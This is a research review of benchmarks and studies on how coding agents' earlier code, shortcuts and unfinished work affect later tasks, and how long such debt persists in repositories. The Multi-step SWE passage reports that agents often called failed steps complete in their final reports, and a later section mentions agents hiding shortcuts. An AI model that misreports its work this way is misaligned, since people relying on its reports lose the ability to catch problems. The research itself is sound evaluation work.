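Several benchmarks have agents work through a chain of tasks, each starting from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch, each in three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. For one program, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the first version has to rewrite much of it for the second.

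A stage counts as solved only if the program passes that stage's tests and those of every earlier stage. The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages under this rule and 28.1% when the earlier tests didn't count. No model completed a whole program.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For a function f, CC(f) is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which grows with every branch such as an "if". SLOC(f) is its number of lines. Then

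mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose the export code has four small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and a large one with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 and the large one has 12 × 10 = 120, so erosion is 120/200 = 0.60. If the next agent adds its new code to the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 16 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.71. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

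*SWE-CI* replaces invented programs with real project histories. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, chose 100 pairs of versions from 68 projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent looks at which of the later version's tests still fail and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent implements them. If n(c) is the number of those tests that version c passes, c₀ is the starting version and c* the target, then progress is

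a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀))

This applies as long as the code passes at least as many tests as it did at the start. Below that, the denominator is n(c₀), so a score of −1 means that the agent has broken everything that worked. The final EvoScore is a weighted average over the rounds, where γ is at least 1 and a higher γ gives later rounds more weight:

e = Σ γⁱa(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Agents whose progress goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 both average 0.6, but with γ = 2 they score 0.69 and 0.51, respectively. Because n(c) is a net count, an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others appears to have done nothing, so Chen and colleagues report regressions separately. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half.

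*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first presented as EvoClaw, uses larger pieces of work. It divides the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a group of commits that together deliver something useful. The average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. The score combines recall, the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed, with precision, which is roughly the number of tests fixed divided by the number fixed or broken. An agent that fixes all 17 tests and breaks 17 others has a precision of about 0.5 and a score of about 0.68, even though 99.7% of the old tests still pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score over a whole sequence, 38.03%. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, while the tests they had broken accumulated.

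*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, has the longest steps. Nine models were given 69 chains of 5 to 15 steps, 574 steps in all, with two to four hours for each step. In one chain, the agent has to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then update it through five versions of the language. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of its steps but completing every step in only 18.5% of its runs. For 38 of the chains, no model completed every step. In about half of the failed steps, the agent described the step as complete in its final report and named no problem, so an agent that relied on the report would have had no warning.

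### Harder tasks or worse code?

Agents succeed less often later in these chains. In *Multi-step SWE*, the models together passed 40.7% of steps in the first fifth of a chain and 27.8% in the last. The natural explanation is that agents struggle with the code they wrote in earlier steps, but the later steps might also be harder in themselves.

On the same benchmark, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. A gap like this can appear even when earlier work has no effect, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose half the chains are easy for an agent, with an 80% chance of passing any step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A step that follows a pass probably belongs to an easy chain, so the agent would pass about 72% of those steps, but only 23% of the steps that follow a failure. Zeng and colleagues could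 check for this by starting each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones, but they leave that to future work.

The problem is worse in *SWE-CI*, where later tasks depend on what the agent has already done. An agent that left out PDF export would get it again as its next requirement, while a more successful agent would move on to something else. Because the two agents would then have different tasks, their later results are not a fair comparison of how hard their existing code is to change.

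Deng and colleagues also ran each milestone separately, starting from the developers' own code, and models scored above 80%. The milestones' difficulty alone therefore can't explain the 38% score in the sequential runs. But in those runs the agent also carried a long working session from one milestone to the next, which may explain some of the drop.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference. It collected 100 chains of related bugs, 304 in total, from 54 Python projects and tested the agent on each bug from two starting points. In one, the code contained the developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs in the chain. In the other, it contained the agent's own earlier fixes, and the agent started a new conversation for each bug. The table shows how many bugs GPT-5.5 fixed in chains of three, averaged over three ways of managing its context.

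| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

Later bugs were slightly easier when the agent started from the developers' code, but its success rate fell by more than half when it started from its own. Across all seven models and all positions, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' code and 36.5% when starting from their own. Letting the agent keep its conversation raised the lower figure only to 36.9%, which suggests that the problem is in the repository and not in what the agent has forgotten.

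Much of that trouble came from work left undone. Jin and colleagues looked at 663 later failures. In 318 of them, the same agent had fixed the same bug when it started from the developers' code. Where they could trace such a failure to a particular file, missing edits outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine to one. In the medical-imaging library MONAI, for example, the developers' fix changed five files. The agent changed only the two named in the bug report, and a later test failed because the supporting changes in the other three were missing.

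It isn't clear that the agent should have made those changes, since nobody asked for them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later tests depend on details that an agent couldn't have inferred from the earlier reports. They also kept only chains in which another model, starting from the developers' code, had fixed more than half of the bugs, which favours the developers' code as a starting point. A fair estimate needs later tasks that don't depend on unstated details of the developers' solution.

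### The same task from two histories

Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain with this in mind. *ChainSWE* can separate a task's difficulty from the effect of the code it starts from, contrary to what they argue, because it includes runs that start from the developers' fixes. SWE-Maintain goes further than *ChainSWE* in checking its tests, estimating how much results vary by chance, and separating starting code that already fails tests from code that doesn't.

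SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three tasks based on changes that developers made in that order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. An agent attempts the second and third tasks in two settings, one where the repository contains the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and one where it contains the agent's own changes for them. The model, instructions, limits and hidden tests are the same in both settings. Every task begins in a new session, so only the repository carries over.

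Let Yᴰ be 1 if the agent solves a later task from the developers' code and 0 if it doesn't, and let Yᴬ be the same for its own code. The quantity that the study estimates is the mean paired difference:

Δ = E[Yᴬ − Yᴰ]

If an agent solved 30 of 100 tasks from both starting points, 20 only from the developers' code and 10 only from its own code, then Δ = (10 − 20)/100, or −10 percentage points. Tasks solved from both or from neither cancel out, so a task's difficulty alone can't lower the estimate.

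The comparison would still be unfair if a later task required behaviour that an earlier task's tests reject. Suppose the first task tests that exported dates read 05/12/2026, and the third asks for 2026-12-05. An agent that did both jobs correctly would fail the first task's test. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues apply the developers' three patches in order and, after each one, run the tests for that task and all earlier tasks. When a later patch deliberately changes behaviour that an earlier test covers, they drop that test from that point on. They keep an episode only if every remaining test passes at each step. If an earlier test then fails in the agent's version of the repository, the cause is the agent's code and not a conflict between tasks.

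They also had reviewers confirm that every hidden test checks something the instructions ask for. The developers' own tests covered 192 of the 300 tasks. For the other 108, the researchers wrote tests from the instructions without looking at the developers' solution.

The comparison covers 1,996 pairs of later tasks from five coding systems, each run with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On these tasks, the agents' solve rate was 5.6 points lower when they continued from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. On the first task of each episode, both settings start from identical code, so any difference is due to chance. That difference was 1.8 points in favour of the runs that later continued from the agent's own code.

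When the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass, the agents' success rate was 33.6% when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own, a loss of 14.0 points. The loss in *ChainSWE* was larger, probably in part because every chain consists of bugs in overlapping code, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain are unrelated to the earlier ones.

### Where the loss comes from

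Pan and colleagues divided their pairs by whether the agent's own starting code already failed tests of earlier work (inherited test failures).

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 points | −7.6 points |
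| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 points | −1.4 points |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 points | −5.6 points |

About 68% of the starting points had inherited failures. Weighted by the number of pairs, these starting points account for 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on the new task.

The 1.9% mainly shows that agents rarely fix old faults by accident. Under the stricter rule, an agent that starts with a failing test has to make it pass to count as successful, but nobody told the agents to do so or showed them the test. The 7.6-point loss on the new task is better evidence that unfinished work makes the next change harder, because that measure doesn't count the old tests.

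In one example, an agent had to make a tool that reads code changes accept them as a string of text. The agent's code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to accept strings in another part of the same tool. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied its earlier line-splitting approach and failed for the same reason.

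Most inherited failures seem to come from tasks the agent hadn't finished rather than old features it had broken. The agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so roughly 57% of the second tasks must have begun with failing tests. For the overall share to be 68%, about 78% of the third tasks must have begun that way. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no usable change for the preceding task. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and the agents also did 4.4 points worse on the new task in these cases.

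When the starting code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Some agents might have already done part of the next task, which would make their own code look better than it was, but Pan and colleagues found that this was rare. They removed the few tasks that the agent had already solved and some that they couldn't check, which left 619 pairs. On these pairs, agents did 2.7 points better from their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. They conclude that agents leave debt mainly as failing tests rather than as code that is harder to maintain.

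### How far does that conclusion reach?

The pairs with sound starting code are a selected group, because agents left sound code mostly when the earlier tasks were easy. The later tasks in this group were also easier. Agents starting from the developers' code solved 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% in the other group. Comparing both settings on the same tasks removes that difference in difficulty, but it can't show how badly organised code from a hard task would affect the next task, because such code usually fails its tests too and is therefore in the other group. A direct test would be to repair only the inherited failures, leave the rest of the agent's code unchanged, and rerun the next task.

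The interval also depends on the measure. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse when they started from their own sound code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. The data are therefore compatible with a modest drop in performance.

The projects are small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and half of the developers' patches changed 17 lines or fewer. An agent can read most of such a project before it starts, so poor organisation may matter less than it would in a much larger program. Problems also have little time to build up over three tasks. Each setting ran only once per task, so any single pair could differ by chance, but the small difference on the first tasks suggests that chance doesn't explain the average.

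Both models are relatively cheap. A stronger model would finish more of the early tasks and leave fewer failures, so the 68% shouldn't be applied to the best agents of late 2026.

Hiding the tests from the agent probably matters more than any of this. In a well-run project, developers add tests for each new feature to the repository, where the next agent can run them. An agent that sees a test fail at least has a chance to fix the code. The 14-point loss occurs when nobody runs the old tests, and Pan and colleagues recommend running them after every change.

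Even running the old tests would miss some unfinished work. If an agent finished everything in the export feature except password protection, the repository would pass every test, including the weak one for password protection, and count as sound. The request to email protected PDFs would then depend on a function that ignores the password.

In a similar case from one of the episodes, an agent had to make a scheduling tool work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file. The agent changed only the lines that the task exercised, and passed the tests for that task and the next. But code that the developers added later relied on the replacement. On the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version because the agent had not defined it.

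### When code that passes its tests still costs something

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* provides the main evidence against Pan and colleagues' conclusion. Its CodeThread experiments compared agent and human code that passed the same tests. The researchers took tasks from four benchmarks and removed the contents of the functions that each task would change, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent wrote new contents, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed all the pass-to-pass tests and hadn't already solved the upcoming task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once on its own version and once on the developers'.

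The experiment used four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks on agent code than on human code, by up to 13.1 points. Over the 406 tasks available for all four models, the average loss was about 5.5 points. In 64% of the 454 cases where only one version led to success, that version was the human one. Each model ran each version only once, and the smallest benchmark had only 16 tasks, so the results for individual combinations are less reliable than the overall direction.

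The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. A loss of 5.5 points is just outside the interval for sound code in SWE-Maintain. CodeThread is also a more demanding test of inherited code, because the agent always rewrites the functions that the next task changes. In SWE-Maintain, 78 of the 200 later tasks don't touch any file that an earlier developer patch changed. CodeThread includes large professional projects, and the biggest loss came from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks tend to span several files.

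CodeThread also found differences in the code that fit the idea of hidden unfinished work. Agents sometimes changed how a function handled bad input, for instance by using a default value where the original raised an error. When the agent had changed such behaviour, the odds that only the human version led to success, rather than only the agent's, were 1.8 times as high as when it had not. The original functions had been used for years, and some of what they did was probably in neither the tests nor the request given to the agent. If so, part of what the study calls poor maintainability is missing behaviour that no test had caught.

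This can explain only part of the loss. A model acting as judge linked the changed behaviour to the failing test in about a fifth of the cases it examined, and the researchers couldn't identify a cause for most of the others.

### Does untidier code make later tasks fail?

The code in *SlopCodeBench* clearly got worse by the benchmark's own measures. Agent programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion rose about five times as much per stage as it did between sampled commits in those repositories. That ratio is hard to interpret because a stage adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large one.

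Chen and colleagues found a related pattern on tasks the agents had solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models followed surface conventions, such as naming rules and line length, better than the developers' code did, but code from all 20 scored worse than the developers' on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account.

Neither result shows that the untidy code caused later failures. Orlanski and colleagues never ran a later stage from a clean reference program, so their falling success rates have the same two possible explanations as any other chain. But they also tried warning agents in the prompt against wordy and over-engineered code, which allows a rough test. If erosion were a major cause of failure, reducing it should have raised success rates.

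| Model | Erosion, usual prompt | Erosion, warning prompt | Stages solved, usual prompt | Stages solved, warning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

None of the models solved more stages with the cleaner code, and GPT 5.5 solved noticeably fewer. The prompt may have distracted the agents from getting the program right, which could hide a benefit of cleaner code. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that erosion was limiting how many stages they solved.

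*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* found that the complexity and length of the agent's first change didn't predict whether the next task would fail. In the other paired study, Pan and colleagues similarly found no association between failure on the next task and any of six properties of earlier changes, such as their size and how many other parts of the program they affected. They had only 36 such failures to analyse, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The most consistent pattern was that agents did better when an earlier change had already reached the functions that the next task needed.

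Untidy code might instead make later tasks slower or more expensive, even when agents complete them. SWE-Maintain found little sign of this. On the 325 tasks that agents solved from both starting points with all tests passing, they used about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) when they started from their own code. One system, OpenHands, used 19% more.

Some leftovers show up only as extra work. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) looked at three outdated lines in the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents, such as a test command that no longer worked. The agent followed the outdated line in 133 runs and still found the right place in 130 of them, mostly by searching the repository. Counting only solved tasks would miss this extra work, and because the agents could work around the outdated line, they didn't fix it for the next agent.

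### When a person makes the next change

In all these experiments an agent makes the later change, and its difficulties may differ from a person's. An agent can read a 240-line function in a moment and search a whole repository without getting tired. A developer may find the same function exhausting to read, but may also notice a missing feature that the agent would overlook. The CodeThread researchers didn't have people make the later changes because they would have had to recruit many developers.

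In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues asked developers to extend code that others had written with or without an AI assistant. The developers made their changes without AI. The earlier use of AI neither clearly helped nor clearly hindered them. In one subgroup, code first written with AI scored slightly better after the changes on CodeHealth, a measure of how maintainable a file is.

This is reassuring about AI assistance under human control, but it is weaker evidence about agents that work alone for hours. A developer who uses an assistant can notice a stub or a failed test before handing the code over. The assistants were also older, and *Echoes of AI* describes the tools available when it was written as already far more capable. An equivalent study of today's agents would give developers a repository from an unattended session, with its failing tests and placeholders left in, and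 measure how long they took to make the next change.

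## How long do shortcuts and known defects stay in real repositories?

Experiments with chains of tasks stop after a few changes, but a shortcut in a real project can stay for years. A repository keeps its history, so researchers can find the commit that added a shortcut and check whether the shortcut is still there months later.

### Following one shortcut

Suppose the export agent had written its ten-minute timeout into line 40 of a configuration file. To measure how long the setting stays, a researcher records the commit that added it, looks for it in each later version, and notes the first version without it. In the meantime, someone may rename the file or add twelve lines above the setting, which would move it to line 52.

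Much of the research follows warnings from static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, examined an established method for matching the warnings in two successive versions. It tries four rules in turn:

- the same position and the same details
- the same details, at most three lines away after allowing for the edit
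- the same details and identical code
- similar code, in case someone has renamed or moved the file

A warning with no match in the later version counts as removed. In one example, three similar warnings are on lines 201, 203 and 205, and an edit further up moves them to lines 205, 207 and 209. The method matches the warning that was on line 205 with the one now on line 205, which used to be on line 201. It then reports two warnings as removed and two as new, although none of the three was edited.

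Li and Yang checked 2,006 supposedly removed warnings from four Java projects and found that only 64% were gone. Counting a warning as removed when it is still there makes shortcuts look shorter-lived than they are. Their method recognises renamed code and matches all the warnings between two versions together, which raised overall precision from 64% to 90%.

A warning can disappear without anyone fixing the problem. Of the 1,278 warnings that had really disappeared, developers had fixed only 138 (11%). The rest disappeared for other reasons, such as deleted code. One large deletion can remove many warnings at once, so the share fixed could be very different in other projects.

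To tell whether the timeout was fixed, a researcher would have to look at what replaced it. The old code would be gone if the company deleted the export feature, but customers would then have no exports. It would also be gone if someone rewrote the feature so that large exports finish within thirty seconds, which would be a real repair.

### Warnings in AI-written commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of tracking to about 302,600 commits by five AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot and Claude. The commits came from 6,299 public repositories, and each had an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as a bot's login.

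The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit. They counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such warnings, in 9% of the commits. To check whether each warning was still there, they analysed the latest version of each repository, following renamed files, and looked for a warning from the same rule with similar code around it.

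Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The other 77% were not necessarily fixed, because the method counts an issue as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the file. The researchers also collected commits from every branch. Some of those commits may never have reached the main version, so their issues would be missing from the latest version even though nobody removed them.

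The tracking is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand and found that the survival label was correct for 84.8% of them. The error rates they found imply that the method labelled 45 issues as surviving when 48 really were, so its mistakes nearly cancelled out. They may not cancel out in the full dataset, where the share labelled as surviving is half as large. If the method mislabels surviving issues and non-surviving issues at the same rates as in the sample, the true share that survive is about 16%. If instead the "surviving" and "not surviving" labels are each wrong as often as in the sample, the true share is about 33%.

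The age of the issues also complicates the figure.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

In the table, the share of issues still present does not fall steadily with age, even though older issues have had more time to disappear. The rows contain different issues from a changing mix of projects and tools, and the researchers checked only once whether each issue was still there. Most issues may disappear within weeks, while developers are still working on the same feature, and the rest may tend to stay. Testing this would require checking the same issues every month. More than half of the tracked issues were less than three months old, so 22.7% is not an estimate of how many will stay for good.

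### Why a style warning is not a temporary fix

Code smells, which make code harder to maintain but rarely break it, account for 89.3% of the issues. Typical examples are unused variables and error handlers that catch every kind of error. Many of these would do little harm if they were never removed. A temporary fix, by contrast, leaves work that somebody still has to do.

Static analysis would also miss much of the export agent's unfinished work. It wouldn't flag the ten-minute timeout, because that is a valid setting. It would probably flag the password function for never using the password it receives, since unused arguments were the second most common issue in the Python code. But if a developer simply deleted the argument, the tracking would record the issue as resolved even though the exported file was still unprotected.

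The correctness issues, 6.0% of the total, are closer to known defects. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, the coding agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash when it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. The 22.7% combines all types of issue, so it can't show how long defects like this usually last. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

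### What a human comparison would add

Without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether 22.7% is high. Liu and colleagues decided against one because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so supposedly human commits would include AI-written code.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) makes a similar comparison over a shorter period, using merged agent and human pull requests from the same repositories. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' pull requests had a verified follow-up fix, and the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests. If that ratio applies to the raw percentages, the human figure would be about 2.8%. Of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, 69.6% were written by the agent that wrote the original.

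A follow-up fix shows that the original had a defect and that somebody dealt with it. These figures leave out shortcuts that everyone ignores for a month, so we can learn little from them about how long shortcuts stay in a repository.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much longer comparison. It is a registered report, which sets out the method before the researchers collect results, so it has no findings yet.

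The researchers will use issues that developers of mature open-source projects fixed before 2021, when AI-written code was rare. For each issue, an agent will get the description and the code from before the fix, but not the project's history. They will then run static analysis on the whole codebase twice, once with the developers' fix and once with the agent's. They plan to test GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5.

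To compare the agent's fixes with the developers' over many releases, Coppola and colleagues will add the difference for each fix to the project's real measurements. Suppose a project's estimated debt was 100, 110 and 120 hours in three successive releases, and the agent's fixes would have added two more hours per release than the developers' did. If those differences accumulate, the simulated figures are 102, 114 and 126 hours, so debt grows by 12 hours per release instead of 10.

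The simulation can't show how long an agent's shortcut would last, because no developer works on the agent's code in it and could remove the shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that adding up the differences ignores how changes affect one another, and call the result a first-order approximation.

The plan requires the agent's code to be syntactically valid but describes no test of whether it resolves the issue, so an agent that left out half of a fix could appear to add less debt than the developer who finished it. The models may also have seen the original fixes in training, which would make their code look more like the developers'.

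### Comments that admit a shortcut

Developers often mark postponed work with a comment such as TODO, FIXME or "temporary workaround". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. It is the most direct record of postponed work in a repository, because the author says something is missing. Tools such as *SATDBailiff* (2021) can follow these comments through a project's history, but they find only what somebody wrote down. In the export example, only the password function had a TODO.

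In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) looked for code comments that mention AI and admit technical debt. They collected 6,540 distinct comments about AI-generated code, written between November 2022 and July 2025 in public Python and JavaScript projects. With a keyword search and a manual check, they narrowed these to 81 that admitted technical debt.

Of these 81 comments, 33 concerned poor design, 17 missing functionality, 17 missing tests or verification, 11 defects and 3 documentation. One developer wrote of a function from Copilot, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". Missing tests or verification made up 21% of the comments, compared with about 2% in an older dataset that didn't focus on AI. This suggests that developers accept some AI-written code before checking it.

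The sample is small and can't show how common the problem is. The search only found comments that named an AI tool, and a TODO written by an agent probably wouldn't. Al Mujahid and Imran also didn't follow the comments over time, so it's unknown how many of the 81 shortcuts are still there.

### The historical record for human code

Older studies did follow such comments, in code written almost entirely by people. They provide a historical baseline, although today's projects may behave differently.

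Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, studied five Java projects. By their counts, developers had removed between 31% of the comments, in Hadoop, and 85%, in Log4j. (The paper's own range of 28% to 82% counts only removed comments attached to a particular method.)

The researchers then examined 1,983 of these removals. In 292 cases, or 15%, someone had only moved or reworded the comment or renamed the file. Among the rest, 20% to 50% of the comments, depending on the project, disappeared because someone deleted the whole class or method. Only 8% of the removals were mentioned in the commit message, so a search of commit messages would miss nearly all of them.

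Estimates of how long the comments last vary widely. Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, found median lifetimes of about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) reports averages of 82 to 613 days from earlier research. Averages tend to be higher than medians because a few comments stay for years. In two of the projects covered by *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026), even the median was above 490 days. All these figures cover only comments that have been removed.

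*Evidence is All We Need* (2024) includes those comments. It covers 49 projects and only methods at least two years old, and it tracks methods even after developers rename or move them. Developers never removed over 61% of the comments. In four fifths of the projects, this share was no higher than about 60%, so projects with many old comments raise the overall figure. Of the comments developers did remove, 60% had lasted at least 100 days and 20% had lasted more than 1,000.

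This 61% is for comments in methods at least two years old, whereas Liu and colleagues' 22.7% is mostly for style warnings less than six months old, so comparing them doesn't show that AI-written shortcuts disappear faster.

Today an agent may also remove shortcuts and the comments that mark them. *Pomona* (2026) describes a system at Bloomberg whose agents can target TODOs and outdated comments. Such an agent could delete a comment but leave the shortcut in place, so a study has to check the code as well as the comments.

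### A persistence test for temporary fixes

A comment's age doesn't show that the work it describes is overdue. It can be right to keep a temporary fix for a year if the permanent solution depends on another company's release. The evaluator needs to know when the fix should be removed.

Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, studied comments that state this condition. One in Hadoop marks a workaround "to remove after HADOOP-11938", another issue in the project's tracker. In ten Java projects, they read 1,530 comments that referred to an issue and found 133 in which developers were waiting for an issue to be resolved. The table shows what had happened to those comments. The split between same-day and later removals comes from the paper's percentages.

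| Outcome | Comments |
|---|---|
| Removed before the issue was resolved | 54 |
| Removed, with the issue still open or rejected | 9 |
| Removed on the day the issue was resolved | 16 |
| Removed later | 14 |
| Still there, with the issue resolved | 10 |
| Still there, with the issue not resolved | 30 |

Of the 133 comments, 40 (30%) were still there, but the condition had not yet been met for 30 of them, so only ten were overdue. Across all 133, the condition had been met for 40 comments while they were in place, including these ten and 14 that were removed late. The overdue share of those 40 is therefore 25%. Four of the 14 late removals came more than a year after the issue was resolved.

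Two of the overdue comments show why a test has to check the code too. One described a planned change to what a function returns. Developers had already made that change, so only the comment was out of date. The other was a note to mark a method as obsolete once an issue closed. The issue had closed long before, but nobody had marked the method.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to a coding agent's temporary fixes:

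1. **Mark each fix at creation.** When the agent stops, a reviewer reads the diff and the transcript and lists every temporary fix, including those that the agent didn't mention. Otherwise an agent that hides its shortcuts would get the best score.
2. **State the condition for removal.** This must be an event that the evaluator can observe. For the timeout, it could be the release of a system that runs large exports in the background. "When there is time" would never trigger a check.
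3. **Wait for the event or cause it.** In a benchmark, building the background system could be the next task, with no mention of the timeout in the request.
4. **Check after a fixed period, such as 30 days or the end of that task.** The evaluator looks for the temporary fix in the code and tests whether large exports finish.

The two checks in the last step give four possible results.

| Ten-minute timeout | Large exports finish | Result |
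|---|---|---|
| Gone | Yes | Properly replaced |
| Gone | No | Removed without a working replacement |
| Still there | Yes | Overdue |
| Still there | No | Overdue, and the problem is back |

In the third case, the evaluator can set the timeout back to thirty seconds and run a large export again. If the export finishes, the temporary timeout was no longer needed. If it fails, the service still depends on the temporary fix. The evaluator should count cases where the whole feature was deleted separately. The persistence rate is the number of overdue fixes divided by the number of fixes still in place when their condition was met.

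The evaluator should keep the list outside the repository, because a label in the code would remind the next agent to remove the fix. A second set of runs with visible labels would show how much they help. If the labels worked well, a team could solve much of the problem by requiring agents to write them.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately. Liu and colleagues followed AI-written code, but their warnings had no condition for removal. Zampetti and colleagues separated accidental removals from changes to the code itself, and Maipradit and colleagues checked whether conditions had been met. Both studies used comments in older projects. None of these researchers had a reviewer list an agent's temporary fixes when it stopped and then tested the software once each condition was met. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources on AI-assisted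 development and found no standard benchmark for technical debt. Chains of tasks would be the quickest way to start, because the evaluator can decide when each condition is met instead of waiting months for it.

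## Why do studies of agent-written code over time disagree?

Nobody has yet followed a list of an agent's temporary fixes through a real project. Several teams have instead followed all the code that agents added and compared it with human code, but their results conflict. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that agents' lines stayed unchanged longer than human lines in the same projects. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found no clear difference. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' code changed more over time than human code.

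Other researchers counted later work on a file or a pull request. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted later commits to the file each pull request changed most. *Who Finishes the Job?* counted verified fixes.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared the published methods to find out how much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure. Popescu and colleagues, for example, checked whether all the lines added by a pull request's first commit were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks.

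| Study | What it follows | For how long | Agent code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines added by a first commit | Up to 3 weeks | Changed sooner, by a small margin |
| Sawada and colleagues | Files | 6 months | About half as many commits in the first month, then a narrowing gap |
| Xia and Miller | Lines | Up to 13 months | No clear difference overall, but more bug fixes |
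| Kraishan | The most-changed file of each pull request | 90 days | Fewer commits per changed line for three agents, human level for two |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Pull requests | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix |
| *Will It Survive?* | Lines | At least 5 months | Changed later if every pull request counts equally, no clear difference if every line does |

Some of these results are compatible. Most of an agent's lines can last, and its files can have few later commits, even if its pull requests are more likely to need a fix. But *Will It Survive?* and Popescu and colleagues both measured how long added code stays unchanged, and they found opposite results.

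### Measuring the life of a line

A line merged in July has had less time to change by December than a line merged in January. A simple percentage of unchanged lines would therefore make newer code look more durable. Survival analysis, a set of methods for data on how long something lasts, corrects for this.

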